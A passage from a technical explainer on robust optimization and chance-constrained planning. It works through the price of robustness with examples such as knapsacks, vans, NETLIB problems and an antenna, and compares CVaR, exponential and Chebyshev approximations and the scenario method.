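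Full protection treats every item as 10% heavier than its nominal weight. The packed items can then have a total nominal weight of only 1/1.1 of the limit, so the planner loses 9.1% of the capacity but only 5.5% of the value. The loss of value is smaller because the planner can choose what to leave out. If items were divisible, the best plan would pack them in order of value per unit of weight, highest first. This is a standard result, and Shao restates the proof of a known version for problems with several options per item. When capacity shrinks, the planner drops the packed items with the least value per unit of weight. Here, the lost capacity was worth about 60% as much per unit of weight as the average of the nominal plan (5.5/9.1).

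Going from a 0.57% bound on the probability of violating the constraint to full protection lowers the knapsack's value by another 4 percentage points, more than twice the loss from all the protection before it. In the diet problem, the last step added almost nothing to the cost because juice, whose vitamin content was known exactly, became the better choice. The planner has no such alternative in the knapsack problem because every item's weight is uncertain.

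The 1.54% loss is calculated under nominal data, so it excludes losses from overweight knapsacks. The nominal plan fills the knapsack almost completely and is overweight roughly half the time. The protected plan gives up about 86 in value, so it is better on average if an overweight knapsack causes a loss of more than about 174, or 3.1% of the nominal value.

Their second experiment used a portfolio of 150 stocks, in which the stocks with higher expected returns also had wider ranges. The nominal plan puts all the money into one stock and has an expected return of 1.200 per dollar invested. As Γ rose, the expected return fell to 1.168, while the simulated probability of a shortfall fell from 0.53 to 0.0007. The reduction in expected return is 2.7% of expected final wealth, or 16% of expected profit.

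Diversification keeps the reserve needed for this protection small. If each stock's return can vary by 0.15, a dollar in one stock needs a reserve of 0.15. A dollar spread equally over 150 stocks has 150 terms of 0.001, so a budget of 30 needs a reserve of only 0.03. The fall in shortfall probability is partly due to lower targets, however. A shortfall is a return below the protected value that the model calculated for that portfolio, and this value is lower for the protected portfolios. The nominal portfolio has to reach 1.200, which it fails to do about half the time.

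### When the probability guarantee fails

The guarantee can fail in three ways, and a van with 24.3 kg to spare illustrates each of them.

- **Dependent errors.** If one faulty scale weighed all the parcels, they all have the same error and nothing cancels. With an error equally likely to be anywhere within ±1 kg, the van is overweight 38% of the time.
- **Asymmetric errors.** If the labels are on average 0.5 kg too low, the load is on average 50 kg heavier than the labels indicate, and almost every van is overweight.
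- **Ranges that are too narrow.** If the errors can really reach 2 kg, then 24.3 kg is only enough for a budget of 12.15. The bound rises from 1% to about 13%.

In a problem like PILOT4, where the coefficients are fixed but unknown, the budget still defines a set of protected values but has no probability attached to it.

Bertsimas and Sim extended the model to deal with dependence. Each coefficient becomes its best estimate plus the effects of several independent sources of error:

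aⱼ = āⱼ + g₁ⱼη₁ + g₂ⱼη₂ + …,

where ηₖ is between −1 and 1 and gₖⱼ is the effect of source k on coefficient j. The budget now limits how many sources can be at their worst at once. The reserve is the sum of the Γ largest source effects, and the effect of source k is |gₖ₁x₁ + … + gₖₙxₙ|.

If ten scales each weighed ten of the parcels, the van's load has ten sources of error, each of which can change it by up to 10 kg. A 1% guarantee then requires Γ = 8.2, so the van needs 82 kg of spare capacity instead of 24.3 kg. Dependence can also reduce the price of robustness, because one source may push two coefficients in opposite directions, and a plan that uses both cancels part of the error. But the planner must know the sources and their effects, and leaving out a common source brings back the original problem.

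### A price curve for buying electricity

*Robust Procurement Planning for Community Choice Aggregators* studies a local electricity buyer that faces uncertain market prices from 2025 to 2040. The buyer can build solar, wind and storage, buy power when it has too little and sell its surplus. The model allows import prices only to rise above the forecast and export prices only to fall below it. The paper states Γ as a percentage of all the uncertain prices. The highest useful value is 50%, because the buyer never imports and exports in the same hour.

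The price of robustness reaches about 14% at Γ = 28% and levels off at about 15%. Most of it is lost export revenue. As protection increases, the plan includes less solar capacity for producing surplus power, which lowers investment and offsets part of the loss. The term for worst-case prices rises, then falls because the plan gradually stops depending on the market.

These percentages compare a protected plan at bad prices with the nominal plan at forecast prices, much like the ratio Goerigk and Schöbel call pessimistic. The researchers also tested three of the portfolios on 157 price histories, most of them synthetic. The table shows costs in billions of dollars.

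| Γ | Cost at forecast prices | Average cost in the test | Average of the worst 5% | Worst 5% relative to the portfolio's own forecast cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5.3 | +1.3% |
| 8% | 5.5 | 5.3 | 5.6 | +0.6% |
| 40% | 5.8 | 5.6 | 5.8 | −0.8% |

At forecast prices, the most protected portfolio costs about 12% more than the unprotected one. It also costs more on average and in the worst 5% of cases. The researchers recommend considering a moderate budget such as 8%, since it removes about half of the gap between a portfolio's worst cases and its own forecast cost. That makes the bill more predictable but not lower. On these figures, a buyer who mainly wants to keep costs down would be better off with the unprotected portfolio, even in bad years.

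One likely reason is that the planning model fixes imports and exports before prices are known, whereas imports in the test varied with prices. The buyer could apparently adapt, so it needed less protection than in the model. The comparison of worst cases is also slightly uncertain, because three of the 157 runs for the unprotected portfolio did not finish and the worst 5% consists of only about eight runs.

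This buyer also cannot use the probability bound to choose Γ. For the 8,760 hourly prices in a year, the formula gives Γ = 219, or 2.5% of the prices, for a 1% violation probability. But electricity prices stay high or low for long periods, and every deviation in this model hurts the buyer, so the prices are neither independent nor symmetric, as the bound requires them to be.

### Sizing the set from forecast errors

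A planner can measure how wrong past forecasts were instead of assuming ranges and independence. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (Zhao, Jiang and Qi, 2026) does this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past errors into a region with a stated probability of containing the next outcome. The method works with any forecasting model, even one whose inner workings the planner can't inspect.

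The planner first chooses a score that measures the size of a forecast error. One option resembles a budget of uncertainty:

score = |u₁ − û₁|/w₁ + … + |uₙ − ûₙ|/wₙ,

where uⱼ is the actual value, ûⱼ the forecast and wⱼ a typical error. The planner then calculates the score for past cases that the forecasting model did not learn from, and sorts the results. With 99 past cases and a target of 95%, the 95th smallest score becomes the radius η. The uncertainty set contains every outcome with a score of at most η.

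The guarantee assumes only exchangeability, meaning that the new case is equally likely to take any rank among the old ones. The errors within a case can depend on each other, because the score measures them together. They can also be lopsided, and the score may weight forecasts that are too high differently from those that are too low. But the 95% is an average over all cases, so coverage may be lower in some recognizable situations, such as holidays.

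Zhao and colleagues also derive a limit on the price of robustness. For convex problems and scores that behave like distances, the protected cost exceeds the cost with perfect information by at most

2η(L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂ + …),

provided that the true data fall inside the set. L₀ is the most that the objective can change per unit of score, Lᵢ is the same for constraint i, and λᵢ is that constraint's shadow price. If the sensitivities and shadow prices stay the same, a forecasting model with half the error halves this limit.

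When only the objective is uncertain, and under some further conditions, they obtain a marginal cost of reliability:

marginal cost = κ / f(η).

Here κ is the cost of increasing the radius by one unit (called fragility, a term from robust satisficing), and f(η) is the density of past scores around the current radius. Suppose one more unit of radius costs $200. If that unit covers another 1% of cases, a percentage point of reliability costs $200. At a larger radius, where one more unit covers only another 0.2%, a percentage point costs $1,000. Reliability can therefore be expensive because the plan is sensitive to errors or because few past cases have scores near the radius, and the planner can calculate which of these applies.

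In a simulated knapsack problem with uncertain item values, the budget-shaped set at the 95% level contained the true values 94% of the time. The protected plan had an average realized value of 1,310, against 1,311 for a plan based on the forecast alone, although the forecast-based plan had little to lose in this test. An ellipsoid at the same level, built without the forecast to cover all the variation in the data, led to an empty knapsack because it included outcomes so bad that packing nothing was the safest choice.

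The researchers then planned a week of replenishment for products from Dingdong Maicai, a Chinese online grocer. At the 90% level, the best conformal plan cost 7.7% less than the plan based on the forecast alone, and the budget-shaped set gave the cheapest plan of the three shapes at every level they tried. The grocer would probably save less than this. The researchers multiplied the actual demand by random factors between 0.8 and 1.4, which raised it by 10% on average and favored plans with extra stock. They also measured forecast errors on other products in the same week as the test. A grocer ordering for next week has only errors from past weeks, which are less useful if demand has changed since then.

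## Predicting when protection is cheap and when it is expensive

Full protection raised the cost of the diet by 20% and lowered the value of the knapsack by 5.5%, but the vitamin contents could be wrong by 20% and the weights by only 10%. For each 1% of error, then, the diet costs an extra 1% and the knapsack loses 0.55% of its value. In other problems, this ratio of price to error ranges from zero to several thousand. A planner can often tell from the nominal plan whether it will be high or low.

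### Large violations that are cheap to prevent

The best-known examples of a low price of robustness come from Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, the original study of the NETLIB problems. They treated a coefficient as exact if it was a simple fraction or belonged to an equality constraint, and as uncertain otherwise. Errors of only 0.01% caused a constraint violation in PILOT4 equal to 210,000% of the right-hand side, yet protecting against errors of 0.1% worsened the optimal objective value by less than 1% in every problem.

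PILOT4's constraint 372 shows how both results can be true. With the nominal plan's quantities filled in and each term rounded, it reads

104,958 − 53,661 − 24,404 − 10,405 − 6,843 − 5,560 − 4,036 − 25 ≥ 23.4.

The first term has an exact coefficient of 1, and the other seven coefficients are uncertain. The worst violation from errors of 0.1% is huge compared with the right-hand side but only 0.1% of the first term. If the other constraints allow it, raising that term by 0.1% repairs the plan.

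The violation therefore says little about the price. Suppose every uncertain coefficient can be wrong by a fraction e. Full protection of constraint i needs a reserve of e × Sᵢ, where Sᵢ is the sum of the sizes |aᵢⱼxⱼ| of its uncertain terms. Each unit of reserve costs the constraint's shadow price λᵢ, so for small errors

price ≈ e × (λ₁S₁ + λ₂S₂ + …).

Solvers return the shadow prices with the nominal plan, so this estimate doesn't require solving a robust problem. In the diet problem, S is 60 mg and λ is 0.10 per milligram, which gives 6e, or 1% of the nominal cost for each 1% of error. In PILOT4's constraint 372, S is about 105,000, but protection adds little to the objective if λ is small enough. The estimate assumes that the nominal plan and its shadow prices are unique, and it becomes less reliable as errors grow and the best plan changes.

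### Prices at larger errors

*Reducing conservatism in Robust Optimization* (Roos and den Hertog, 2018) reports that, for the same library, some of Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's robust plans had an objective value up to 10% worse than the nominal plan's when errors of 1% were allowed. This larger loss is consistent with a loss below 1% for errors of 0.1%, because both limits are ten times the size of the error.

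Roos and den Hertog allowed errors of 1% and tested uncertain coefficients and uncertain right-hand sides separately. With uncertain coefficients, 41 of the 46 problems had a robust plan. In the published results, the median price of robustness for these problems was 0.3%, with 12 problems above 1% and a maximum of 5.1%. With uncertain right-hand sides, 56 of 61 problems had a robust plan, and the median price was 0.7% and the maximum 9.1%. The medians leave out the hardest cases, the five problems in each test that had no robust plan.

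When they tried other error sizes on a selection of problems, the effect on the objective changed roughly in proportion. PILOT4 fits this pattern. Protecting its coefficients against 1% errors worsened the objective by 3.6% in their test, and Bertsimas and Sim found that full protection against 2% errors worsened it by 7.1%.

| Problem | Size of error | Price of robustness | Price per 1% of error |
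|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack, Γ = 36.8 | 10% | 1.54% | 0.15% |
| NETLIB, uncertain coefficients (median) | 1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Knapsack, full protection | 10% | 5.5% | 0.55% |
| NETLIB, uncertain right-hand sides (median) | 1% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Diet | 20% | 20% | 1% |
| PILOT4, uncertain coefficients | 1% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| PILOT4, uncertain coefficients | 2% | 7.1% | 3.6% |
| AGG3, uncertain right-hand sides | 1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
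| Drug factory | 0.5% | 6.0% of profit | 12% |

The price of robustness for the NETLIB problem AGG3 is 9.1% when its right-hand sides are uncertain, but only 0.2% when its coefficients are. PILOT4 shows the reverse pattern, with a price of 3.6% for coefficients and 0.1% for right-hand sides. A problem's price of robustness therefore depends on which of its data are uncertain.

### Small differences between large numbers

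The drug factory has a high ratio because its profit is a small difference between large sums. The ratio is about 1 when measured against revenue instead. Any objective that subtracts costs from income can produce a high percentage this way, even if the dollar amount is acceptable.

The same thing can happen inside the plan, in which case the denominator only partly explains the high price. In a 2002 survey, Ben-Tal and colleagues design an antenna from 40 concentric rings. The designer chooses a weight for each ring, and the antenna's response in any direction is the weighted sum of the rings' responses. The response must stay between 0.9 and 1 in the directions of interest, and the objective is to minimize the sidelobe level, which is the largest response in other directions.

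| Design | Sidelobe level, exact weights | Weights off by up to 0.1% | Weights off by up to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.018 | 97 to 536 | 2,469 to 11,552 |
| Robust, ellipsoidal set | 0.065 | 0.0653 to 0.0657 | 0.0657 to 0.0712 |
| Robust, full ranges | 0.110 | 0.1095 to 0.1099 | 0.1077 to 0.1151 |

Both robust designs assume errors of 0.1%. Full protection makes the sidelobe level about six times as high, which by the default definition is a price of robustness of roughly 510%, or 5,100% per 1% of error. An error of 0.1% in the weights can change the response by 536 only if the rings' contributions add up to more than 500,000 before they cancel. The nominal design thus gets its score from cancellation that no real device can reproduce. The robust designs perform no worse than the nominal antenna would when built.

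They also remain good when the errors are twenty times larger than planned, although the ellipsoidal design then misses the required range by up to 0.009. Most of the price of robustness here comes from giving up the cancellation, and further protection adds little to it. Scaling up the price at 0.1% in proportion to the error would therefore have greatly overstated the price at 2%.

### When a smaller budget saves little

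A budget of uncertainty removed most of the price of robustness in the knapsack problem, but Bertsimas and Sim reduced it much less by relaxing the protection of PILOT4. They attribute the smaller reduction to PILOT4's few uncertain coefficients, at most 29 in any constraint, because independent errors cancel reliably only when there are many of them.

Constraint 372 has 26 uncertain coefficients, so the binomial bound requires a budget of about 13 for a violation probability below 1%. But only seven of the 26 terms are nonzero in the nominal plan, so a reserve for the 13 largest covers them all and gives full protection. The three largest terms account for 84% of the full reserve, so even a budget of 3 would reduce it by only 16%. Whether a budget will help depends on how many terms matter in the plan, which may be far fewer than the number of uncertain coefficients in the data.

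### Protecting each constraint separately

According to Roos and den Hertog, the price of robustness can also be high because a robust plan must satisfy each constraint on its own. Suppose ten towns each expect to need 100 units of a product. Any town may need up to 110, but the total need never exceeds 1,020. If the planner must stock each town in advance and can accept no shortage anywhere, every town needs 110 units, or 1,100 in total. The limit on the total doesn't help, because any town may be the one that needs more. If the planner can accept a total shortage of 20, however, 1,000 units are enough.

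Their alternative limits the total shortage instead:

minimize cᵀx

subject to: the expected value of max(0, b₁ − a₁ᵀx) + … + max(0, bₘ − aₘᵀx) is at most α, and the plan satisfies every constraint under nominal data.

The expectation is calculated under the worst-case distribution with a given range, mean and average deviation. When only the right-hand sides are uncertain, each constraint's worst-case distribution is concentrated on three values (the lowest, the mean and the highest), so the problem remains a linear program. Setting α to zero gives the ordinary robust plan.

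For uncertain right-hand sides, giving up 1% of the objective value could avoid more than 90% of the nominal plan's expected violation in 47 of the 61 problems. GREENBEA, whose objective worsens by 5.1% under full protection against coefficient errors, avoids 84% of the violation by giving up 0.1%. PILOT4 again improves less, avoiding 21% of the violation by giving up 0.1% and 53% by giving up 1%.

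Roos and den Hertog also tried dropping the requirement that the plan work under nominal data. The objective for AGG3 could then improve by 33% with no increase in expected violation. This is useful only if a shortage in one constraint is as acceptable as a shortage in another. They scaled the constraints to make violations comparable, but the NETLIB data don't include what the constraints stand for, so a shortfall in a safety requirement could count the same as one in a sales target.

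### Requirements with no room for error

A robust plan may not exist if a constraint leaves too little room. Suppose a process must deliver between 99.5 and 100.5 units, and the actual output can differ from the planned output y by a fraction e. The plan must satisfy

(1 − e)y ≥ 99.5 and (1 + e)y ≤ 100.5.

With e = 0.1%, any planned output y from 99.6 to 100.4 works. At e = 0.5%, only y = 100 works, and for any larger e no plan does. The price of robustness can be zero right up to e = 0.5%, so a price of zero doesn't show that a slightly larger e would still leave a workable plan.

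An equality constraint is the extreme case. If a plan must satisfy 2x = 10 exactly and the coefficient can also be 2.02, no fixed x works for both values. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski avoided this difficulty by treating the coefficients of equality constraints as exact. That is sensible for a balance such as "stock in equals stock out", where the coefficients are 1 by definition, but their reported loss of less than 1% therefore doesn't apply to problems with uncertain coefficients in equalities. Such problems usually need some quantity that can adjust once the data are known.

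For problems with no robust plan, Roos and den Hertog found that limiting the expected violation worked much better than shrinking the uncertainty set until a robust plan existed. On one such problem, BOEING, their method avoided 80% of the violation from uncertain right-hand sides while worsening the objective value by 1%.

### Alternatives of nearly equal value

Any plan that works for every value in the uncertainty set puts an upper limit on the price of robustness. In the diet problem, three glasses of juice cost 20% more than the nominal plan and their vitamin content is known, so the price cannot exceed 20%, however much the vitamin content of the apples varies. A planner who knows one safe plan can calculate this limit before solving the robust problem.

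Some problems allow more protection without worsening the objective value. GREENBEA has several nominal plans with the same objective value, and Roos and den Hertog found one whose expected violation is about half that of the plan the solver first returned.

*Probabilistic Modeling versus Robust Optimization* illustrates the point with two road networks. In both, the fastest plan sends all the supplies along the shortest route, while a robust plan spreads them over several routes so that a single closure cannot stop them all. One network has nearly parallel roads of similar length, so spreading the supplies adds almost no time. In the other, the only alternative is a long detour around the edge, so the same protection adds much more time. Both networks are illustrative, and the tutorial gives no numbers for them.

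Its case study is closer to the first network. After Typhoon Noru struck the Philippines in 2022, most of the shortest routes from Manila to the towns in the north used a single highway. The method repeatedly finds the most heavily used roads, penalizes them and plans the routes again. After three rounds, truck numbers had fallen from 109 to 38 on the central corridor and from 31 to 22 on the busiest road. Early deliveries were slower, but the original and revised plans both completed about 90% of deliveries within 350–400 minutes. The tutorial calls the price modest but doesn't give it as a percentage. The results show that the supplies are less concentrated, but not how many would arrive if the highway closed.

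### Limits that hold for whole classes of problems

For some problems, theory limits the price of robustness regardless of the data. One example is a maximization problem in which all quantities are divisible, no coefficient is negative, and each constraint sets an upper limit on a weighted sum. If coefficients can rise by up to a fraction e, dividing the entire nominal plan by 1 + e keeps it within every limit, so the price is at most e/(1 + e), or 9.1% for errors of 10%. The robust optimum may be better, as it was in the knapsack problem. This bound doesn't apply to PILOT4, which has both negative and positive terms.

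When items are indivisible, protecting against even tiny errors can sacrifice much of a plan's value. Monaci and Pferschy derived worst-case ratios for the robust knapsack, meaning the smallest fraction of the nominal value that a robust plan can retain. Suppose two equally valuable items each weigh exactly half the limit. If either weight can rise at all, only one item is safe to pack, and the planner loses 50% of the value.

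For errors of up to 50%, the loss can never be greater than this, provided that each item fits on its own at its heaviest. A short argument proves it:

1. Any group of items that weighs at most two-thirds of the limit is safe, because 2/3 × 1.5 = 1.
2. If an item in the nominal plan weighs at least a third of the limit, put it in one group and the rest in another. The item is safe by assumption, and the rest weigh at most two-thirds.
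3. If every item weighs less than a third, add items to the first group until it reaches a third of the limit. It then weighs less than two-thirds, and the remaining items weigh at most two-thirds. If the items never reach a third, the whole plan is safe already.
4. Both groups are safe, and one of them contains at least half the value.

The 50% loss occurs only when there are a few large items. In the knapsack with 200 items, leaving one out changes little, and full protection against errors of 10% reduced the optimal value by only 5.5%. A worst-case ratio therefore poorly predicts the loss in a problem with many small choices.

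Gancarova and Todd studied a different error, in which the constraints are exact but the planner optimizes a slightly wrong linear objective. They proved that the average loss is very small for any bounded set of permitted plans. If the true objective is a unit vector pointing in a random direction, and the planner's objective is that vector rotated by an angle φ, also in a random direction, then the plan achieves on average cos φ times the average optimal value.

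In two dimensions, let h(θ) be the best value attainable when the objective points in direction θ, and h′ its rate of change. The plan that is best for direction θ + φ has a true value, in direction θ, of

h(θ + φ) cos φ − h′(θ + φ) sin φ.

The h′ term averages to zero over the full circle because h returns to its starting value, leaving cos φ times the average of h. With more dimensions, the same argument applies in the plane that contains both arrows.

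An error perpendicular to the true objective and a tenth of its length turns the objective by 5.7° and causes an average loss of 0.5%. The loss is small because a small error usually leaves the best corner of the feasible region unchanged, and when the corner does change, the new one is nearly as good. Halving the error therefore cuts the average loss to about a quarter.

The result assumes that the error is unrelated to the shape of the feasible region. For a particular objective, the loss can be proportional to the error itself, up to the length of the error times the greatest distance between two feasible plans. The average also excludes constraint violations, which caused the failures in PILOT4. If only a linear objective is uncertain and its errors point in no particular direction, the nominal plan is close to the best on average, so a robust plan can gain little.

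## Enforcing chance constraints and paying for the approximation

When a planner replaces a chance constraint with a stricter safe approximation, the price of robustness has two parts:

price of robustness = (exact cost − nominal cost) + (approximate cost − exact cost).

The exact cost is the cost of the cheapest plan that satisfies the chance constraint. Exact cost minus nominal cost is the cost of the requested reliability. The rest of the increase over nominal cost comes from the approximation, which over-satisfies the constraint, meaning that the plan fails less often than the planner permitted.

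### Why solvers need a substitute

Checking even one plan against a chance constraint usually requires simulation. *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization* (Deo and Murthy, 2025) applies an inequality which implies that 38,000 simulated cases are enough to estimate a 5% violation probability to within a tenth of its value with 95% confidence. For a probability of 0.1%, about 2 million are enough. The solver would need such an estimate for every plan it evaluates.

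The set of plans that a chance constraint permits may also be nonconvex, meaning that a mixture of two permitted plans may not be permitted. Suppose an agency stocks two depots. With probability 90% neither depot needs anything, with probability 5% the northern one needs ten pallets, and with probability 5% the southern one does. At ε = 5%, the agency may stock ten pallets in either depot and none in the other. The plan halfway between these two, with five pallets in each depot, fails in both emergencies, or 10% of the time, so it is not permitted. Without convexity, a solver may stop at a plan that no small change improves, even though a better plan exists. *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Optimization under Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2018) notes that chance constraints are nonconvex outside a restricted class of problems, even when each underlying constraint is convex.

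### The same van with four different reserves

Suppose a van may carry up to 1,000 kg and earns $2 per kilogram. The true weight of the load differs from the labeled weight by a normally distributed error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 20 kg. The nominal plan loads a labeled weight of 1,000 kg and earns $2,000, but the van is overweight half the time.

At ε = 5% an exact formula exists, because a normal error exceeds 1.645 standard deviations with probability 5%:

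planned load + 1.645 × 20 ≤ 1,000.

The van keeps 32.9 kg free and gives up $66. The safe approximations below lead to the same formula with a larger multiplier.

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst ε share of outcomes. The planner requires the heaviest 5% of loads to weigh at most 1,000 kg on average. The threshold where this heaviest 5% begins is then also at most 1,000 kg, so no more than 5% of loads are overweight. If Z is the weight above the limit (negative for a legal load), the condition is

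the minimum over t of t + E[max(0, Z − t)]/ε ≤ 0.

The worst 5% of normal errors average 2.06 standard deviations (the normal density at 1.645, 0.103, divided by 0.05). CVaR replaces a step, which is 0 for a legal load and 1 for an overweight one, with a function that is zero up to a point and then rises linearly. According to *Two-sided linear chance constraints and extensions* (2015), no other increasing convex function gives a closer upper bound on the step, apart from rescaling. CVaR also limits how overweight the bad loads are, which the chance constraint does not.

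Exponential-moment bounds, often called Bernstein bounds, rest on the same inequality as the probability guarantee for the budget of uncertainty. For any θ > 0,

Prob(Z > 0) ≤ E[exp(θZ)].

With reserve m and standard deviation σ, the best choice of θ gives the bound exp(−m²/2σ²). Setting this to 0.05 gives m = σ√(2 ln 20), or 2.45 standard deviations. *A Sigmoidal Approximation for Chance-Constrained Nonlinear Programs* (2020) notes that this bound is stricter than CVaR. The bound's advantage is that, for independent errors, the average of the exponential is a product of separate averages, so the planner can calculate it one coefficient at a time.

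A planner who knows only the mean and standard deviation can use the one-sided Chebyshev bound (Cantelli's inequality). An error exceeds k standard deviations with probability at most 1/(1 + k²), so for ε = 5% the multiplier is √((1 − ε)/ε) = √19 = 4.36. One distribution attains this bound, with 5% of loads 87 kg too heavy and the other 95% 4.6 kg too light. The result is a distributionally robust chance constraint, which must hold for every distribution in a stated family. Hou and Roald (2020) observe in *Chance Constraint Tuning for Optimal Power Flow* that such bounds are usually tight for only one member of the family, so the plan tends to be too cautious for the others.

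| Method | Multiplier | Planned load | Revenue given up | True violation probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal plan | 0 | 1,000 kg | $0 | 50% |
| Exact chance constraint | 1.645 | 967.1 kg | $66 (3.3%) | 5% |
| CVaR | 2.06 | 958.7 kg | $83 (4.1%) | 2.0% |
| Exponential bound | 2.45 | 951.0 kg | $98 (4.9%) | 0.7% |
| Chebyshev | 4.36 | 912.8 kg | $174 (8.7%) | 0.0007% |

Of the $174 under Chebyshev, $66 pays for the reliability the planner wanted and $109 for the approximation (the parts are rounded). With CVaR, the approximation costs only $17.

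Stricter targets widen the difference between the methods. At ε = 0.1% the exact multiplier is 3.09, compared with 3.37 for CVaR, 3.72 for the exponential bound and 31.6 for Chebyshev, which would leave 632 kg of the van empty. Deo and Murthy prove more generally that as the permitted violation probability approaches zero, CVaR's relative excess cost vanishes for light-tailed data, such as normal errors. For heavy-tailed data, where extreme values are much more common, it settles at a constant factor. For example, if the probability of exceeding z falls like 1/z³, the worst outcomes average 1.5 times the threshold at which they begin, however strict the target.

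### One promise for several constraints

A joint chance constraint requires several constraints to hold together with probability 1 − ε. The usual approximation is the union bound, under which the probability that at least one constraint fails is no greater than the sum of the separate failure probabilities. If a company with five vans allows each van a 1% chance of being overweight, the chance that any van is overweight is therefore at most 5%.

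Each van then needs a multiplier of 2.33. If the five errors are independent, the exact requirement is 2.32, so the union bound is nearly exact. If one faulty scale gives all five loads the same error, a multiplier of 1.645 would be enough, because the loads are overweight together or not at all. In that case the union bound costs an extra $27 per van and reduces the violation probability from 5% to 1%. Hou and Roald warn about the same problem in power networks, where some constraints are perfectly correlated and only a few are ever at risk of being violated.

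### Planning against sampled scenarios

The scenario method needs no formula for the distribution. The planner draws N independent cases, from a model or from records, and finds the best plan that works in all of them. For the van, this means leaving spare capacity equal to the largest sampled error.

How many cases are enough? A load that would be overweight more than 5% of the time passes 90 independent tests with probability below 0.95⁹⁰, or 1%. With 90 scenarios the planner can therefore be 99% confident that the violation probability is at most 5%. For a convex problem with n decision variables and confidence 1 − δ, a standard sufficient number is

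N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + n).

At ε = 5% and δ = 1%, the formula gives 4,185 scenarios for a problem with 100 variables. It overestimates the number needed, giving 225 for the van when 90 are enough.

The largest of 90 normal errors averages about 2.47 standard deviations, so the van gives up about $99 on average and is overweight about 1.1% of the time. Most of the over-satisfaction comes from requiring confidence, because the planner has to allow for an unlucky sample without large errors. The reserve also depends on which scenarios are drawn, so another 90 would give a different one.

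### Excess cost in benchmark problems

*Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* (Dumouchelle, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliable such plans are and how much objective value they lose. The three test problems were packing a knapsack with up to ten capacity limits, matching pairs within resource budgets, and finding the most profitable path through a network. The weights or resource needs varied with a standard deviation of 20%. The study tested every plan on a million new scenarios and compared its objective value with the best found by any method that met the required reliability.

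The table shows the largest instances at ε = 5%. Each cell gives the excess loss of the plans that met the target, followed by the share of plans that met it.

| Method | Knapsack | Matching | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact normal formula with union bound | 2.5% (100%) | 2.2% (100%) | 6.3% (100%) |
| CVaR with union bound, 1,000 scenarios | 2.5% (100%) | 3.9% (100%) | 7.4% (100%) |
| Mixed-integer model, 1,000 scenarios | 0.3% (5%) | 0.8% (80%) | 0.3% (75%) |
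| Search with certified selection | 0.05% (100%) | 0.06% (100%) | 0.1% (100%) |

Over all sizes and targets, the normal formula lost 1.6–7.5% and CVaR lost 0.9–10.4%, in addition to the loss from requiring reliability at all. The normal formula is practically exact for each separate limit, so nearly all of its loss must come from the union bound, which is loose here because the limits share the same random errors.

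A safe approximation also stops being safe if the planner estimates it from too few samples. Splitting ε = 1% across ten limits allows each a violation probability of 0.1%, so 1,000 scenarios contain about one case from the tail that CVaR averages. With that many scenarios, only 35% of the CVaR plans for the largest knapsacks met the target. With 10,000, all of them did, and the excess loss rose from 0.9% to 2.4%.

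Deo and Murthy studied a firm choosing supply capacities for dozens of distribution centers with uncertain demand. The quantities in the CVaR plan were about 1.12 times those in the optimal chance-constrained plan when demand was light-tailed, and about 1.93 times when it was heavy-tailed.

They also planned from 1,000 observed demands and measured how often the plans failed. With light-tailed demand, a plan with a target failure rate of 5% failed 10.0% of the time and cost 121.7. To get the true rate below 5%, the firm had to set the target at 1%, which gave a failure rate of 4.7% and raised the cost by 14% to 138.3. In a version with heavy-tailed demand and separate constraints, lowering the true rate from 6.7% to 3.7% raised the cost by 41%. Much of the price in such problems is therefore the cost of reliability itself, which a better approximation cannot remove.

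### Recovering the excess

The simplest remedy is to tune the multiplier. Hou and Roald do this for optimal power flow, which schedules generators at the lowest cost within the limits of the network. They start with a range from zero to the Chebyshev multiplier, solve the problem at the midpoint and count violations in 10,000 samples. They lower the multiplier if violations are too rare and raise it if they are too frequent. For the van, the first midpoint is 2.18, where 1.5% of loads are overweight. The second is 1.09, where 13.8% are overweight. The third is 1.63, where 5.1% are, which is close to the exact answer. The search also works for joint constraints, because it counts a violation whenever any constraint fails.

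Deo and Murthy instead scale the whole CVaR plan down until it fails exactly as often as the chance constraint allows. This removed 5–15 percentage points of excess cost with light-tailed demand and 50–120 points with heavy-tailed demand.

Tuning replaces a proof with a test result. A planner who tries many plans on one sample and keeps the best is likely to pick one that was lucky on that sample. Dumouchelle and colleagues correct for this in their search, which generates 1,000 candidate plans and then checks them all on new scenarios. With K candidates and V new scenarios, every true reliability is within

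√(ln(K/δ)/(2V))

of the measured one, or higher, with probability 1 − δ. For 1,000 candidates, a million scenarios and δ = 5%, this margin is 0.22 percentage points, so the planner demands 95.22% in the test to be sure of 95%. The van would pay less than $1 for this certificate. In the benchmarks the certified plans met the target in every instance, with an average excess loss of at most 0.64% when errors were normal and 1.03% when they were heavy-tailed, skewed or correlated.

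That small margin depends on having a million scenarios, which normally only a model can supply. With 1,000 real observations and the same number of candidates, the margin is 7 percentage points, so even a plan that never failed in the test could not be certified at 95%.

A mixed-integer model removes the approximation instead of tuning it. Each scenario s gets a variable zₛ that is 1 if the plan may fail there and 0 if it must work, and the model requires

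z₁ + … + z_N ≤ εN.

*Explicit Ensemble Learning Surrogate for Joint Chance-Constrained Optimal Power Flow* (2025) gives this model for power line limits. The model handles joint constraints without a union bound, but it is exact only for the sampled scenarios. Because the solver selects which sampled scenarios may violate the constraints, it finds plans that look more reliable on the sample than they are. In the tests by Dumouchelle and colleagues, the solver found no plan that met a 99% target for the medium and large knapsacks using 1,000 scenarios, even after running for about an hour on each.

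As a compromise that keeps a guarantee, the planner can draw more scenarios than the scenario method requires, discard some of the worst and protect against the rest. With 1,000 scenarios, the van's planner can discard the 34 largest errors and still be 99% confident of meeting the 5% limit. The multiplier falls from 2.47 to about 1.81 on average, the loss falls from $99 to $72, and the true violation probability rises from 1.1% to 3.5%. With more decision variables, the planner can discard fewer scenarios, because there are more ways to choose discards that make the plan look better than it is.

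### Over-satisfaction as insurance

All these remedies assume that the samples come from the right distribution. If they don't, the slack that tuning removes may have been useful. The van's reserves show how much protection that slack gives.

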